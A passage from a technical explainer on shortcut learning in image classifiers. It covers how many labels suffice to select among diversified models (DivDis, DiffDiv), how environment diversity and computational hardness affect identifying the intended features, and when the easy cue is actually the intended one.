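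Inspection still depends on outside knowledge, since someone has to know which region should matter. The teacher who judges edited images in CFKD supplies the same kind of knowledge. Inspection also works badly for cues that share the same pixels. A heat map over a green square looks much the same whether the network responds to the color or the shape. If green and square indicate different classes in the task, a label for a green square would distinguish the two.

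### How many labels are enough

For random labelling, Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the difference in error rate between the best head and the second-best, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. Then

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels suffice, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random samples is likely to lie from its true value. For one head, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. The probability that this happens to any of the $N$ heads is at most $N$ times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Setting $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

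For two heads, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the formula gives $2 \times 4.38 / 0.25 \approx 35.1$, so labeling 36 randomly chosen examples is enough. The table shows how this number changes.

| Accuracy gap | 2 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 141 | 266 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,659 |

The number of models matters much less than the gap. A small gap is also less of a problem than it appears from the table, because confusing two nearly equal models raises the error rate only slightly. Even if the error rates of the two best models differ by less than $\Delta$, the same number of labels gives the same probability of choosing a model whose error rate is within $\Delta$ of the best one's.

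The bound is conservative. Consider a perfect animal head and a perfect ground head on a balanced disagreement set, where they disagree on half of the images and the gap is 0.5. Labelling randomly chosen images fails only if the heads agree on every labelled image. With five labels, this has probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so five labels are enough where the formula gives 36.

The experiments used few labels too. On the images that join a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues chose the image by disagreement, and 32 were enough when they chose at random. DivDis reached a little over 75% accuracy on this task, and a head that followed the digit would be right half the time, so the gap was roughly 0.25. For a gap of that size, the formula gives 141 random labels. The team used 16 labels, chosen by disagreement, for Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-rays. The bound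 does not apply to labels chosen this way, because it requires a random sample.

Fewer labels are also needed when they are used only to select a model. On the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis used 4 labelled images from the target data and had higher worst-group accuracy than two methods that used 128, DFR and ordinary training with the labelled images added. However, DivDis also relied heavily on a large set of unlabelled images in which the cues varied separately. Selection can only return a model that already exists, so it hardly helped when Lee and colleagues applied it to independently trained networks.

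Choosing the training settings can require more labels. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with results an earlier paper reported for other methods on the original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the correlation is partial. Each method has one result from tuning for worst-group accuracy, which requires shortcut labels, and one from tuning for average accuracy on the target data, which does not. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when it was tuned without shortcut labels, while DivDis's fell only from 85.6% to 81.0%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice with shortcut labels and 40.6% without them. Some of the published robustness of other methods therefore depends on labels that developers would not have if they did not know the shortcut.

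### Selecting networks from a DiffDiv ensemble

DiffDiv produces 100 networks, most of which still use the shortcut, and its diversification objective lowers their accuracy on diagonal images. Scimeca and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by keeping part of each ensemble. They kept every network that the WCST-ML test had assigned to a cue other than the shortcut, then added others until the subset held 15% to 99% of the ensemble. The table shows the mean percentage accuracy on diagonal validation images before and after selection.

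| Objective | DSprites | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 → 100.0 | 92.0 → 94.3 | 85.7 → 87.3 |
| $l_1$ | 78.4 → 86.1 | 81.6 → 82.4 | 65.9 → 73.7 |
| $l_2$ | 76.2 → 86.4 | 75.7 → 77.6 | 65.0 → 71.6 |
| cross | 85.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 85.6 | 74.5 → 82.8 |
| kl | 78.6 → 87.2 | 83.7 → 85.8 | 67.2 → 71.3 |
| div | 91.6 → 98.0 | 82.6 → 86.8 | 85.7 → 87.3 |

On DSprites, selection recovered between about a third and three quarters of the lost accuracy. On UTKFace it recovered little, because the ordinary ensemble gained 2.3 points from the same procedure and only div gained more. With div on CelebA, no network had moved away from the pale-skin cue, and the figures are the same as for the ordinary ensemble. In all these cases, selection raised the mean by removing weaker networks, not by improving any individual network.

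DiffDiv is supposed to work without off-diagonal images labelled for each cue, but the step that preserves diversity requires them. The team tested all 100 networks on such images to find the ones that no longer relied on the shortcut. A developer who has only a diagonal set cannot run this test. Selecting by diagonal accuracy alone would be a poor replacement because it would favour the ordinary networks that follow colour.

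Even with the test, the procedure keeps networks for every cue without choosing between them. The effect on the ensemble's vote depends on the subset's size, which Scimeca and colleagues do not report. For instance, the 23 networks that relied on gender after training with $l_1$ would be a majority in a subset of 40 but a minority in a subset of 50.

The disambiguation stage of DivDis could fill this gap, though neither version of the DiffDiv paper tries it. A person could label a few of the generated images on which the networks disagree, then keep the networks that agree with the labels. If shape is the intended cue, for example, anyone can label a generated green square by its shape. The formula's numbers for 100 models would be pessimistic here, because networks that use the same cue give nearly the same answers. Malformed samples would be a bigger difficulty, because the networks may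 disagree most about blobs that no person can label, and the labeler would have to skip those. In some of the DSprites ensembles, no network relied on shape, so the labels could only show that the right model was missing.

### What several environments can reveal

Environment labels led IRM to the right cue in both versions of the coloured digits. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (ICML 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues ask how different the environments must be and how much computation the search for the right cue takes.

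In their model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers. The intended features span $k$ dimensions of this space and have the same relation to the label in every environment. The shortcut features span the other $d-k$ dimensions and behave differently in at least one environment. The separation parameter $\gamma$ measures by how much. For images with the same intended features $x$, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest average of shortcut feature $j$ across environments. Then

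$$\gamma = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $X_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the intended features of a random image. In the cow example, suppose that the ground under similar-looking cows has an average greenness of 0.9 in one country and 0.4 in another. If this is the only shortcut feature and the difference is the same for all cows, $\gamma$ is 0.5.

Most of the explicit results concern shortcut features that depend on the label, $X_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$, where the strength $\mu_e$ can differ between environments. If $\mu_e$ is the same everywhere, then $\gamma = 0$ and all environments have the same distribution, so no amount of data identifies the intended features. For example, diagonal sets from ten countries would be no more informative than a set from one country if the cows were all on the same kind of grass.

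If $\gamma$ is above zero, the number of images needed from each of the $E$ environments is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Every method has a substantial worst-case error when the number of images is well below this number, but some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow well beyond it. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of images needed, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

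Zhou and colleagues checked the pattern on artificial data with $d=20$, $k=4$ and four environments, and measured the share of the four intended features that a method found. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20% to 100%. Picking four features at random would give 20%. Using 2,000 images instead of 200 increased the share from 70% to 100%. The formula does not strictly cover these data because it assumes that the differences between environments affect every shortcut direction, which for 16 directions requires at least 17 environments.

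The results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" one. But Zhou and colleagues raised diversity by lowering the shared bias between bird and background from 0.9 to 0, which also weakens the shortcut. Ordinary training, which ignores the environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. On coloured digits with $\gamma = 0$, the environments should not help in theory, but IRM still had a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, 61% against 54%, so some of its advantage must have another source.

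### Possible in principle, but perhaps not computable

Even with enough data from different environments, finding the intended feature may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the intended feature from a moderate number of examples but, if a certain assumption holds, no fast algorithm can. A fast algorithm is one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, whereas the running time of an exhaustive search grows exponentially. For the artificial data with 20 features, a search has to compare only 4,845 sets of four, but with 200 features, 40 of them intended, it would have to compare about $10^{42}$ sets of 40.

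Zhou and colleagues start their construction with the problem of finding which few of many measurements jointly predict the label, which they assume is hard. They then add one shortcut feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. Any fast method that recovered the intended direction would also solve the original problem. Related results on finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network (the planted clique problem) motivate the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows directly from them.

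The added shortcut in this construction is easy to identify because its correlation with the label changes across environments. It is harder to find the predictive feature among the remaining measurements. The theorem therefore shows that the intended cue can be hard to learn even when environments expose the shortcut, which is somewhat different from showing that the shortcut is hard to remove. The theorem also concerns specially built worst cases. In a separate experiment on artificial data that did not use this construction, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer examples.

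The statistical results assume normally distributed features, a label that depends linearly on the intended features, and an intended part whose distribution is the same in every environment. The sample-size formula also assumes certain regularity conditions. Photographs satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the diversity from a trained network's features, by measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If it varies little, they advise collecting images from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

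### Environments and generated images

A diffusion model trained on a diagonal set cannot replace new environments as a source of information about the intended cue. Let $I$ be the intended cue, $D$ the training data and $G$ the generated images. The program computes $G$ from $D$ and random noise, so

$$p(I \mid D, G) = p(I \mid D).$$

If the training data fit two intentions equally well, generating more images with a diffusion model trained only on this data does not reveal which one is correct. A generated image of a cow on sand can make two classifiers disagree and is useful for a person to label, but it does not come with a label. A generator pretrained on other, captioned images can add the missing information, because people have written captions such as "a cow on a beach" that apply the word "cow" to the animal on unusual ground.

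Comparing environments adds information because it shows how real correlations change from place to place, but it identifies the intended cue only if that cue is the stable one. Chest drains accompany treated collapsed lungs in every hospital, so a comparison of hospitals might find the drain as stable as the signs of disease in the lung. To expose the drain as a shortcut, developers would need to know that treatment matters and have a group of untreated patients.

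### When the easy cue is the intended one

An easy cue is not necessarily a shortcut. A machine that sorts tomatoes by ripeness should use colour, so a network that relies on colour more than shape has learned the right rule. Scimeca and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that rejecting a cue may not help when the task is aligned with it.

When colour was the intended cue for the coloured digits, ordinary training reached 80.1% accuracy, but EIIL, which in effect treats the ordinary model's preferred cue as suspect, reached only 17.8%. Whether suppressing the easy cue helps depends on how likely that cue is to be wrong. If $q$ is the probability that colour is intended, a pure colour classifier has an expected accuracy of $10 + 75q$ per cent on these test images, and a pure shape classifier $75 - 65q$ per cent. Relying on shape is better only if $q$ is below about 46%.

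Labels are an easier way to decide than a guess about $q$. The two classifiers differ in accuracy by 65 points if shape is intended and by 75 if colour is, so by Lee and colleagues' formula, labels for 21 random examples from the test source would be enough in either case. Training several models and then selecting one also leaves the ordinary colour model available, which suppressing colour during training rules out. But here too, the diversification objective may have lowered the accuracy of every network in the ensemble, including those that use colour, so it makes sense to include an ordinarily trained network among the candidates.
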